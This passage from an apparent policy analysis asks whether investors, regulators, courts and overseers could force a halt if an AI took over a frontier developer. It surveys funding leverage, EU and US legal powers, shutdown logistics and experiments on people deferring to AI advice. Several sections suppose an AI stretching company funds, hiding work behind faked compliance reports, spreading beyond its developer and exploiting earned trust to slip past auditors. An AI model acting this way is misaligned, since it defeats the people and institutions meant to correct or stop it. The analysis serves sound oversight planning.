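| Runway if every customer also leaves | 46 months | 9–14 months |

The table makes Anthropic's finances look stronger than they are, because its computing bills are about to rise steeply. The $70.7 billion due over the year is $5.9 billion a month. Suppose everything else costs another $2 billion a month, about twice what it did in the first half of 2026. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would lose about $27 billion over the year, or a ninth of its money. If every customer left, its money would last about 30 months at this rate of spending,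 though later bills would shorten that somewhat.

Anthropic could also make its money last longer by ending its two deals to rent computing from SpaceX. They will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can end them on 90 days' notice. Suppliers and partners have offered it conditional financing that the table leaves out. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's case that a lack of finance is unlikely to hold back computing growth in the near term.

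### Months are too long

Even the shortest runway in the table is long compared with the incidents of 2026, such as the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents were loose for days. If every investor and customer abandoned OpenAI on the day somebody noticed a takeover, and the company kept paying its bills, H (the time needed to force a halt) would be nine months or more.

Companies usually collapse before they spend their last dollar, because suppliers start asking for payment in advance and staff look for other jobs. But an AI could make the money last longer. Training uses far more computing than running a finished model, as Karnofsky's arithmetic showed, so an AI that had what it needed could put off the next training run. It might also stop paying some bills if it expected to have spread beyond the company before anyone collected. An unpaid supplier could then switch off its machines,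 but the company's dependence on those machines is separate from its dependence on money, and switching them off can work much faster.

Losing customers might even help the AI for a while. Anthropic pays the same for much of its computing capacity whether or not it uses it, so the machines that had been serving those customers could run the AI's own projects instead.

Insolvency does not delete a model. The weights would be among a failed developer's most valuable property, and its creditors would want to sell them to someone who would run them.

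Threatening to cut off funding could work much faster than cutting it off. Managers who suspected a takeover but were going along with it would care about the next funding round, so an investor might get an inspector into the building within days by making an inspection a condition of investing. Deceived managers might also agree, since they would expect the inspector to find nothing. The threat would fail if managers had already lost control, because they could not give investors what they wanted.

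### A developer with a rich parent

Google DeepMind has no investors of its own. It belongs to Alphabet, which made more than $130 billion in profit in 2025, mostly from advertising. Outsiders who wanted to cut off DeepMind's money would have to cut off Google Search's income too. Alphabet still raises money from outside, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions a plan to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout. If investors had refused, Google would probably have built less or more slowly, but DeepMind would have stayed open.

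Alphabet's managers, however, could take away DeepMind's budget with a single decision, without first persuading hundreds of investors. They have refused DeepMind before. Its founders spent years asking Google for more independence, and Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting it. Their control of the budget is a stronger funding check than any investor has over Anthropic, but these managers run the parent company, and if they were deceived too, no outside funder could easily take their place.

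### How funders use their power

Investors have the most power before they pay. They often promise a large sum and release it in stages, as the company meets agreed targets. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google could tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. The chip maker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as AMD's chips were delivered and put to use.

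An AI that did excellent work would help the company meet targets like these. The targets concern sales and deliveries, so none of them would let a funder hold back a payment because the company had lost control of its models. A funder could make payment depend on that control, for instance by releasing each instalment only after an inspector the funder chose had checked the company's records.

Anthropic's public offering also reduced the leverage from these contracts. Google bought about $10 billion of shares and AMD $2.5 billion, and both purchases counted toward their existing commitments. As Zinner points out, Anthropic therefore received $12.5 billion without waiting to meet the conditions. That left Google with $10 billion of conditional financing to provide and AMD with up to $2.5 billion.

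Lenders rely on covenants, which are promises in a loan contract, such as keeping debts below a certain level or sending in regular accounts. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can usually demand early repayment. Missed interest is another common warning sign, but it would be a weak one here. The chip company Broadcom has offered Anthropic up to $42 billion in loans to pay the rent on its equipment, and the 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being due in cash, so Anthropic could go a long time without having to make an interest payment.

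Large investors often ask for a board seat as well, which would let them question managers and see internal papers. At the leading developers, they have mostly not had one. Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI when the board dismissed Altman, but it learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. It then got a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition regulators were examining the partnership. Anthropic's big suppliers are also shareholders, but their shares carry no votes.

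Once investors have paid, they generally cannot ask for the money back. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022 and went bankrupt later that year. To raise cash, its administrators sold the shares to other investors for about $1.3 billion, and Anthropic kept the original $500 million. A crash in Anthropic's share price would likewise hurt its owners and make new shares harder to sell, but it would not reduce the cash the company already has.

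Investors can do severe damage to a company that needs more money by refusing to fund its next round. The office-rental firm WeWork filed to go public in August 2019, but investors who read about its losses and its chief executive's private dealings with the company wouldn't buy shares. He resigned within six weeks of the filing. By October, WeWork was almost out of cash and its largest backer, SoftBank, had taken control. OpenAI could face similar pressure when it needs more money. Anthropic has $239 billion, so it would have little reason to fear such pressure for some years. Investors also learned about WeWork's problems from its prospectus, and a prospectus based on records an AI had falsified wouldn't reveal what was wrong.

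### Whether investors would want to stop it

Suppose an investor owns $1 billion of a developer's shares and suspects that its AI has taken over. A halt would cut her stake to $400 million whether or not she was right. If she does nothing, her shares will become worthless if she is right and keep their value if she is wrong. If p is the chance that she is right, her stake would then be worth (1 − p) × $1 billion on average, so a halt is better for her only if p is above 60%. Someone who lived near the data centre and owned no shares would want a halt at a much lower probability.

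Her third option is to sell. If nobody else shared her suspicion, she could get nearly the full $1 billion. Insider-trading law might forbid the sale if she had learned something confidential, but otherwise selling would be easier and more profitable than starting a fight. The developer would keep running, with a new owner who knew less than she did.

Pension funds and other investors that own shares across the economy have a better reason to act, because a takeover that damaged the economy would hurt all their holdings. But they tend to have a small stake in each company and to know little about any one of them.

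Customers could leave faster than investors could. Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or end their contracts with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). In June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, less than two months' revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Customers showed no sign of leaving after the break-ins of summer 2026. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters, and OpenAI's rose nearly 50%. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes OpenAI's increase to demand for its newer models and business products. Anthropic's growth slowed, but Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to stronger competition and customers' complaints about particular models.

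The break-ins did not deter investors either. Anthropic's offering came afterward and was still the largest on record. People might behave differently if they saw evidence of a takeover, but good results would give them less reason to look for it.

### What funders have demanded so far

A funder has used money to gain influence over safety at a leading developer at least once. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a small non-profit, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it mainly wanted to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Two years later Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, more than 30 times as much, and OpenAI hardly needed the grant after that.

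Commercial investors have demanded different things. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not reorganised its commercial arm into a more ordinary company with ordinary shares by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the reorganisation in October. It had wanted to reorganise anyway, so the condition probably affected the timing more than the decision. Still, the deal shows that funders can set a deadline for changing how a developer is run when they care enough.

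When OpenAI's directors fired Altman, several investors pressed them to take him back. There seems to be no public case of a frontier developer having to stop using a model because an investor or lender withheld money. Some may have asked for safety changes in private, and there would be little public record of a request that the company accepted.

### Funders with too much to lose

SoftBank had already put more than $10 billion into WeWork when the company ran short of cash. SoftBank then arranged a rescue worth another $9.5 billion, and WeWork went bankrupt four years later. A funder with that much at stake may find it easier to believe that more money will save its earlier investment.

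Anthropic's suppliers have similar reasons to keep it going. Broadcom provides equipment, offers loans to help pay the rent on it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November. Google and Amazon own large stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing, and compete with it. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes how the same companies keep appearing as suppliers, shareholders and lenders.

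Firms that few investors in Anthropic have heard of also depend on it. Some developers borrow money to build data centres, relying on Anthropic's promise to rent them. Some of the power arrangements run for 20 years, while Anthropic's leases on Broadcom's equipment last five. If Anthropic halted, a builder with a half-finished gas plant might be unable to repay its bank. All of these companies would have a financial reason to doubt the evidence for a takeover, or to argue for only a short pause.

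A lender with no shares would be more cautious, because it earns the same interest however well the company does and can lose the whole loan if the company fails. This usually makes lenders good monitors. Broadcom has less incentive to be cautious because its shares also give it part of the gains.

Unlike other funders, the cloud suppliers have their own records of how many machines Anthropic is running and when. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers may learn about its business and computing needs, which it considers a commercial risk because they are also rivals. But this knowledge is useful for an outside check, because a supplier worried about its money could compare its records with what Anthropic told its lenders. Zinner found no evidence, however, that any supplier has used its contractual rights to pressure the company, and a supplier that is paid on time has little reason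 to start.

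## Whether regulators and courts could act in time

A government can order a company to stop, no matter how much cash it has. The European Union has a law that comes fairly close to covering an AI takeover. American officials would mostly have to adapt powers created for other problems, such as misleading advertising or hostile foreign governments. Each power requires different evidence, and some take months to use.

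### The European Commission

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand a developer's documents if it states its purpose and legal basis. Article 92 lets it test the model, or appoint experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk. Under Article 93, it can then ask the developer to make the model safer, or to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission needs test results that raise "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk before it can ask for safety measures, but a request to withdraw the model only has to be "necessary and appropriate".

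A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine. *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of a year's turnover is about 11 days' revenue. It would be fewer days of Anthropic's current revenue, because the Commission uses the previous year's turnover and Anthropic has grown fast. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

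In an emergency the Commission could move faster. Its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let it order interim measures before it has opened a case. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the Commission must find that, at first sight, the developer has broken the Act. The rules set no waiting period for such an order.

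They also give investigators much better access than American regulators have. The Commission can ask for everything the company's employees can reach, including the weights and the machines that run the model. It can also make the company turn off any logging that would record what the investigators look at. Otherwise, the AI at an AI-dominated developer could read the logs and learn what the investigators suspected. But the company's representatives have to provide the access, and they might rely on the AI to confirm that the logging was off.

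A more basic weakness is that the Act's strongest measures keep models away from customers, and recalling a model that the company has never sold would achieve nothing. The Commission might try to order a halt to internal use, since the rules allow interim measures other than a market ban. But the servers would probably be in the United States, where the Commission cannot send anyone to disconnect them. It could still threaten to keep the company's other models out of Europe, which would worry managers who had gone along with the AI.

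So far the Commission has only requested information. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's break-ins, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. In December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January.

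Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape from a test, since the Act exempts research. Stanciuc notes that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission, the regulator with the broadest powers, may therefore have to spend its first months of enforcement in a dispute over whether it can use them.

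### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects American consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices. On October 14, 2026, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The agency had begun its inquiry in the summer but confirmed it only two weeks before the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). By the end of October, it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

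The FTC needs little evidence to demand information from a company. If the company objects, the agency has to ask a federal judge to enforce the demand. It also has to go to a judge to stop a practice quickly, and must show reason to believe that the company is breaking consumer law or is about to.

That law could cover a takeover. A developer that tells customers its models are under control is deceiving them if the claim is false and matters to them, even if its managers believe it. The law has no equivalent of the good-faith exemption that would protect deceived managers under California's SB 53. But the FTC would still have to prove that the claim was false, and it would need evidence from inside the company to do so.

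The Federal Trade Commission has made companies destroy AI models before. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without properly asking them. But Everalbum was a small company that had agreed to settle, and nobody suspected that its models had made hidden copies of themselves.

### State attorneys general

State attorneys general can sue under consumer laws much like the FTC's. Curi reports that a group of them sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, accusing the company of misleading users about its chatbot's safety. California's November suit over the escaped agents is more relevant here because the state asked a judge to make OpenAI adopt safeguards.

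The attorneys general of California and Delaware have additional power over OpenAI because it started as a charity, and they supervise how charities use their assets. In October 2025 they let it reorganise on certain terms. The terms give the foundation's safety committee the power to stop a release, and require the commercial company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. The company must also notify Delaware before making significant changes to its governance.

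These terms would help a director who wanted to halt a dangerous model but feared a lawsuit from investors. They don't let either attorney general switch off a model. If OpenAI broke the terms, the attorneys general would have to collect evidence of the breach and go to court. The terms also may not last. Fried told Gioino he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

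Delaware's attorney general can also ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that has abused its legal powers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic are subject to this power, but Delaware hardly ever uses this extreme remedy, and a company's servers would keep running after its charter was revoked.

### Emergency powers and court orders

A president can act much faster than an agency. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, he can declare a national emergency and freeze property the same day. But the threat must come largely from abroad, and a foreign person or country must have an interest in the property. The law would therefore be easier to use against an AI that had already rented servers overseas than against one still inside its American developer.

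Two older laws might also apply. The Defense Production Act, whose main powers Congress renews for limited periods, has long let presidents direct how companies use their materials, services and facilities for national defence. The Communications Act lets a president close wire communications facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war. Using either law to shut down an AI company would go well beyond its usual purpose.

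Courts can strike down such an order, but usually after it has taken effect. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. If a president shut down a developer's data centres on equally doubtful authority, a similar delay would leave plenty of time to examine the machines. No judge has to approve the order beforehand, so the evidence only has to persuade the president.

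A judge can also issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing from the company. Under the federal rules, whoever asks for it must swear to specific facts that clearly show immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period, or for longer if the company agrees. To get a longer injunction, the person suing must normally show that they are likely to win the case and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm.

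An engineer's two mismatched logs would probably not meet that standard. Better evidence would be a log that no longer matched a copy an inspector had sealed, particularly if a cloud provider's records also showed machines doing work the company could not explain. The person suing would also have to show that the developer was violating their legal rights, and a worried neighbour might not be able to.

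### How long real cases have taken

In the table, the time for the FTC and the European Commission runs from July 21, 2026, when OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The break-in had begun 12 days earlier.

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC inquiry | OpenAI's statement, July 21, 2026 | Subpoenas, October 14, 2026 | 85 |
| European Commission inquiry | OpenAI's statement, July 21, 2026 | Formal investigation, if it opens at the end of December or January | 163 or 194 |
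| Musk's suit against OpenAI | First complaint, February 29, 2024 | Jury's verdict, May 18, 2026 | 809 |
| Musk's request for an injunction | Request, November 29, 2024 | Judge's refusal, March 4, 2025 | 95 |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Customers' run, March 9, 2023 | Closure, March 10, 2023 | 1 |
| Boeing 737 MAX 9 | Panel blows out in flight, January 5, 2024 | Grounding order, January 6, 2024 | 1 |

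If an AI needed three months to spread beyond its developer, the FTC would send its first questions about a week before the three months ended. A subpoena or a formal investigation doesn't make the developer stop, so H, the time needed to force a halt, would be longer than the time the FTC takes to send those questions.

OpenAI had shut down the research models by the end of July, though, so the two agencies were investigating something that was already over. Their dates are a fair guide to how long an ordinary inquiry takes, but they don't show how fast the same officials would act if they believed a model was still loose.

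Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its charitable purpose. His case took so long partly because he dropped the first version and filed again in federal court in August 2024, but even from then it took 651 days. He asked the judge to block OpenAI's conversion into a more ordinary company while the case continued. She refused because he had not shown that he was likely to win, but offered an early trial. OpenAI completed the conversion almost seven months before the jury ruled against him. If Musk had won, the court would have been trying to undo a completed conversion, and a court could not undo the spread of an AI.

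Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank so quickly for reasons that mostly don't apply to AI developers. California's banking regulator could take over an insolvent bank without a hearing, and it had simple evidence that the bank's managers could not dispute. The bank ended March 9 with a negative cash balance of about $958 million, and the Federal Reserve's own records showed that it had failed to cover payments due through the Federal Reserve. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also had staff trained to take over a failed bank and run it.

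The aviation case shows how much a regulator's speed depends on the evidence. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft by emergency order. In 2024 it grounded about 171 Boeing 737 MAX 9s the day after one of them lost part of its side in flight. It had the same power when a 737 MAX 8 crashed in October 2018, but it did not ground the fleet until 135 days later, three days after a second crash, and by then most other countries had acted. The damage in 2024 was plain to see, whereas the fault in 2018 was in software and the manufacturer kept saying the aircraft was safe.

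An AI takeover would look more like the 2018 case, at least at first. The closest equivalent to the bank's missing cash is probably a cloud supplier's record of the developer's computing. No regulator currently receives that record routinely.

### Whether governments would want to stop a developer

In early September 2026, people at the leading developers were asking outsiders to restrain their companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios also quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that week and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

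Such statements could matter in court. A judge deciding on incomplete evidence would know that the developer's own chief scientist had doubted whether the company could monitor its models. But most of these people wanted limits on the whole industry, and OpenAI might not accept an order that stopped it alone.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a slowdown the same week. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

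His argument is much weaker against halting one captured developer than against a general pause, because the other American developers could carry on. But rivalry with China, like rivalry between companies, would make officials want stronger proof before acting, and the time spent looking for it would add to H.

The administration has become tougher since September, at least in tone. In October, after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump set up to oversee AI policy, told companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the group adopted its charter on October 15, which gives it until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. One of its leaders is building a system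 for developers to report breaches. The group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the task force. He could presumably put the agency's lawyers to work at once if the White House wanted a developer stopped, but the FTC would be unlikely to oppose the White House if it did not.

### The government's own testers

An official warned of a takeover would want technical advice, and the obvious source is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the Commerce Department's small unit for testing AI models. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. It has had only an acting director since.

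The centre has also stopped publishing its safety reports on particular models, and in August Congress began asking why. In November two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press article published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

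People who defend the closer relationship think it could bring the centre more attention and money. It might also save time, because a tester who found signs of a takeover could tell the president's advisers that afternoon instead of sending a memo up through the Commerce Department.

The arrangement saves some time only if the White House is willing to act. If the advisers preferred to wait, the tester's finding might go no further, because Congress, state officials and investors no longer see the centre's reports and so can't use them to press for action. Britain's AI Security Institute gives outsiders a second source, since it also tests American models and disclosed one of the summer's incidents itself, but it cannot order an American company to do anything.

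### Orders that nobody can carry out

A court order binds people and organisations, namely the company, its officers and employees, and anyone who knowingly helps them break it. It works only if one of them can still control the machines.

Deceived managers would probably obey an order to stop the model, and their engineers would use the company's software to do it. If the AI controlled that software, it could show them an empty cluster while the work continued. The managers would then sincerely report to the judge that they had complied. In July, OpenAI missed a version of its own research model even though nobody was trying to hide it, so an official would be unwise to accept such a report without checking the machines.

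Managers who had gone along with the AI would fight the order, but courts are most effective against this kind of resistance. A judge can fine the company more each day until it obeys, or jail an executive who refuses. Few executives would go to jail for a software system, and both penalties are much harder to ignore than a single fine of $1 million.

Penalties can't make managers who have lost control obey a court order. US courts accept a real inability to comply as a defence against civil contempt, so the judge would have nobody to punish. The managers might even have asked for the order, hoping somebody else could enforce it.

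### Going around the company

A government can bypass the company by sending police to a data centre, freezing bank accounts, or ordering a cloud provider to cut the company off. Courts have already let officials act directly on software when no one who controlled it would cooperate.

In April 2011 the Justice Department obtained a temporary restraining order to disrupt Coreflood, a criminal program that had infected a huge number of computers. The department did not know who was running the program, but the order let it replace the servers that controlled Coreflood and send infected computers in the United States a command to stop running it. Within about ten days, signals from infected American computers had fallen by nearly 90%. The program started again whenever a computer restarted, so the government had to keep repeating the command. Ten years later a judge let the FBI delete hackers'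 tools from hundreds of email servers belonging to American organisations without telling the owners first.

Coreflood had a stop command and didn't change its behaviour when the government used it. A capable AI might have neither weakness. Cutting off its machines would be more dependable than sending them instructions, and cloud providers can cut customers off quickly. On January 9, 2021, Amazon told the social network Parler it would suspend the company's account over posts encouraging violence, and the site went offline about a day later. Parler sued, but a judge refused to make Amazon restore the service during the case.

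However, Amazon acted by choice, and Parler was a small customer. Amazon would be slow to do the same to Anthropic, in which it has invested so much money. An official order would help by making the decision for Amazon and giving it a defence if Anthropic later sued for breach of contract.

Parler was back online about five weeks later with another host. A developer that rents from several suppliers would be harder to shut down even for a day, because officials would have to reach all of them at nearly the same time. If officials cut off one supplier before finding the others, the AI would be warned and still have machines to use. Google DeepMind poses a different problem because its parent company owns much of its computing. Officials could ask the electricity company to cut the power, but data centres have backup generators with fuel for many hours or longer, so somebody would still have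 to enter the building to turn the machines off.

Police normally need a warrant to search a building. A judge can approve one by telephone within hours if there is good reason to think the building contains evidence of a crime. But American computer-crime law generally requires that somebody acted intentionally. If an AI broke into a network without any person intending it, prosecutors might struggle to say who had committed the crime. They could argue that a human ally of the AI had committed it, or that managers had hidden what they knew, but neither argument would work if the AI had acted alone and deceived the managers.

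Even so, the reply is mostly right about a takeover still confined to the company. Frontier models need large buildings full of specialised chips, which governments can seize. Because of the compliance problem, an order addressed only to the developer could fail, but the state might still be able to intervene directly if officials know where the machines are and act before the AI has moved elsewhere.

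They would need to find that out in advance. Large American banks have to give regulators a plan for their orderly failure, known as a living will. A similar plan for a developer could list every site that holds its weights, the suppliers who can disconnect each site, and phone numbers for people at those suppliers who don't depend on the developer's systems. A list that the developer compiled alone might leave out the most important machines, so the suppliers would have to confirm it from their own records. Officials would also have to rehearse the shutdown.

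## Whether overseers would defer to results produced by AI

Even officials with a good shutdown plan would have to believe that a shutdown was needed. Suppose an inspector thinks a developer's AI has taken over, but the company's report, which the AI wrote, gives an innocent explanation for everything she found. The better the AI's record, the more likely her superiors are to believe the report rather than her.

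AI systems have already proved expert critics wrong. In a 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo made a move that professional commentators took for a mistake. The move turned out to be strong, and AlphaGo won the game.

People who have had this experience a few times may reasonably stop arguing. Directors, auditors and officials are busy, and confirming that the AI was right takes time from their other work, so they check less. If the AI then writes a false report about whether people still control the company, its readers will have mostly given up checking, even though a false report on this subject could do the most harm. The AI doesn't have to manipulate anyone first, as it does the investors Christiano describes, because its good record is enough to make people trust the report.

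### When giving way is reasonable

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 99% of the time, a human reviewer is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. Only the AI is right in 19.8% of cases (0.99 × 0.20), and only the reviewer is right in 0.8% (0.01 × 0.80). The AI is therefore right in about 96% of their disagreements, so the reviewer should usually defer to it.

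Doctors have done well by deferring to AI in this way. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, doctors diagnosed ear diseases from images before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. In 395 of those they switched to its diagnosis, and they were then right 95.9% of the time. When they rejected its diagnosis, they were right 31.7% of the time, and professors of ear medicine who did so were right 42.3% of the time.

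But the calculation assumes that the AI's mistakes are random, and a misaligned AI could choose when to be wrong. An AI would say that people still control the company whether or not it had taken over, so its answer is not evidence that they do, however accurate the AI has been about everything else.

Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance of a takeover, and then a test that is right 80% of the time indicates one. Ignoring the AI's denial, she should raise her estimate to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. Her usual rule for disagreements with the AI would put it at 4%. The rule works well on nearly every question but fails badly on this one, so she needs to ask whether the AI would gain from a false answer before she relies on its record.

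*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment that comes closest to showing how an AI might exploit trust. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

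An AI could give thousands of correct answers before its first false one, and it would need to be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. Its readers would therefore have much less chance to become suspicious than the radiologists had.

### Experiments on wrong advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answers "cognitive surrender". They gave people puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult ChatGPT, which had hidden instructions to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

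In the first experiment, participants consulted the AI on about half the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it roughly four times in five. Participants with access to the AI were also more confident in their answers than those without it (77% compared with 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly when they had received more wrong advice.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which a total of 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions and the model so that the AI's advice would be wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the time, and people who could ask it declined 3%. In another, access to AI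 raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

This matters for auditors, who sometimes have to refuse to approve a company's accounts, as EY eventually did at Wirecard. An auditor given a fluent explanation may find it harder to say that she doesn't know.

Doctors trained in AI also followed bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

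| Who took part | Task | Score without AI | Score with correct advice available | Score with wrong advice available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 359 people at a university laboratory | Seven reasoning puzzles | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| 812 people (scores for those with no money at stake) | Six questions about films | 28% | Not tested | 10% |
| 44 doctors in Pakistan | Six written cases | Not tested | 84.9% | 73.3%, with errors in half the cases |

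The doctors' scores look better than the others partly because half of the advice they received was correct. The loss on cases with planted errors was presumably about twice the average loss. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

None of these experiments involved a company in trouble, and most of the participants had little at stake. An AI also usually knows more about films than the people asking it, so deferring to it is normally sensible, but the volunteers were in a setting designed to make deferring a mistake. A company director has much the same reason to defer if the AI has been right about everything else.

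### Evidence that people overlook

Overseers would see how things turned out over months, so they would not have to rely on a single report. Seeing the outcomes ought to correct a mistaken belief. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether it does.

In the first of two experiments, 105 doctors treated 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors learned what happened to each patient immediately after deciding whether to treat.

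The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the favourable label and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for patients with the favourable label and 51 for the others, when the correct figure for both was 50. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the doctors did not realise this.

The labels affected which evidence the doctors collected as well as how they interpreted it. The same could happen to a board whose AI ranks projects by risk. If directors examine only the projects at the top of the list, the AI could keep them from learning much about a project by ranking it low.

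### What makes people check

Money and feedback help people reject wrong advice from an AI. In another of their experiments, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They still scored only 45.5% on puzzles where the AI was wrong, below the 64.2% they scored without AI.

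Marcoccia and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they paid 10 cents for a right answer and deducted 10 cents for a wrong one. With reminders before every question, the share of questions that people with AI declined to answer rose from 2% to 8%. Without AI, people facing the same stakes declined to answer 41%.

Explanations seem to help less. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study in which biased AI advice reduced 457 clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them visual explanations of the AI's judgments did not significantly reduce the loss. An explanation from a misaligned AI would be worse, since the AI could write it to persuade.

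Directors rarely get the kind of feedback that helped Shaw and Nave's participants. They may learn only years later that a report was false, or never find out. Airports have dealt with a similar problem by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans, so that screeners regularly have something to find. A board could similarly have an outside firm plant false statements in its papers and see who noticed. That would train directors to check verifiable claims, but even the outside firm would not know the right answer to many questions about a model's aims.

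People do not always defer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who did not. These doctors could question and examine the patients themselves, but a director usually has no comparable way to examine a model.

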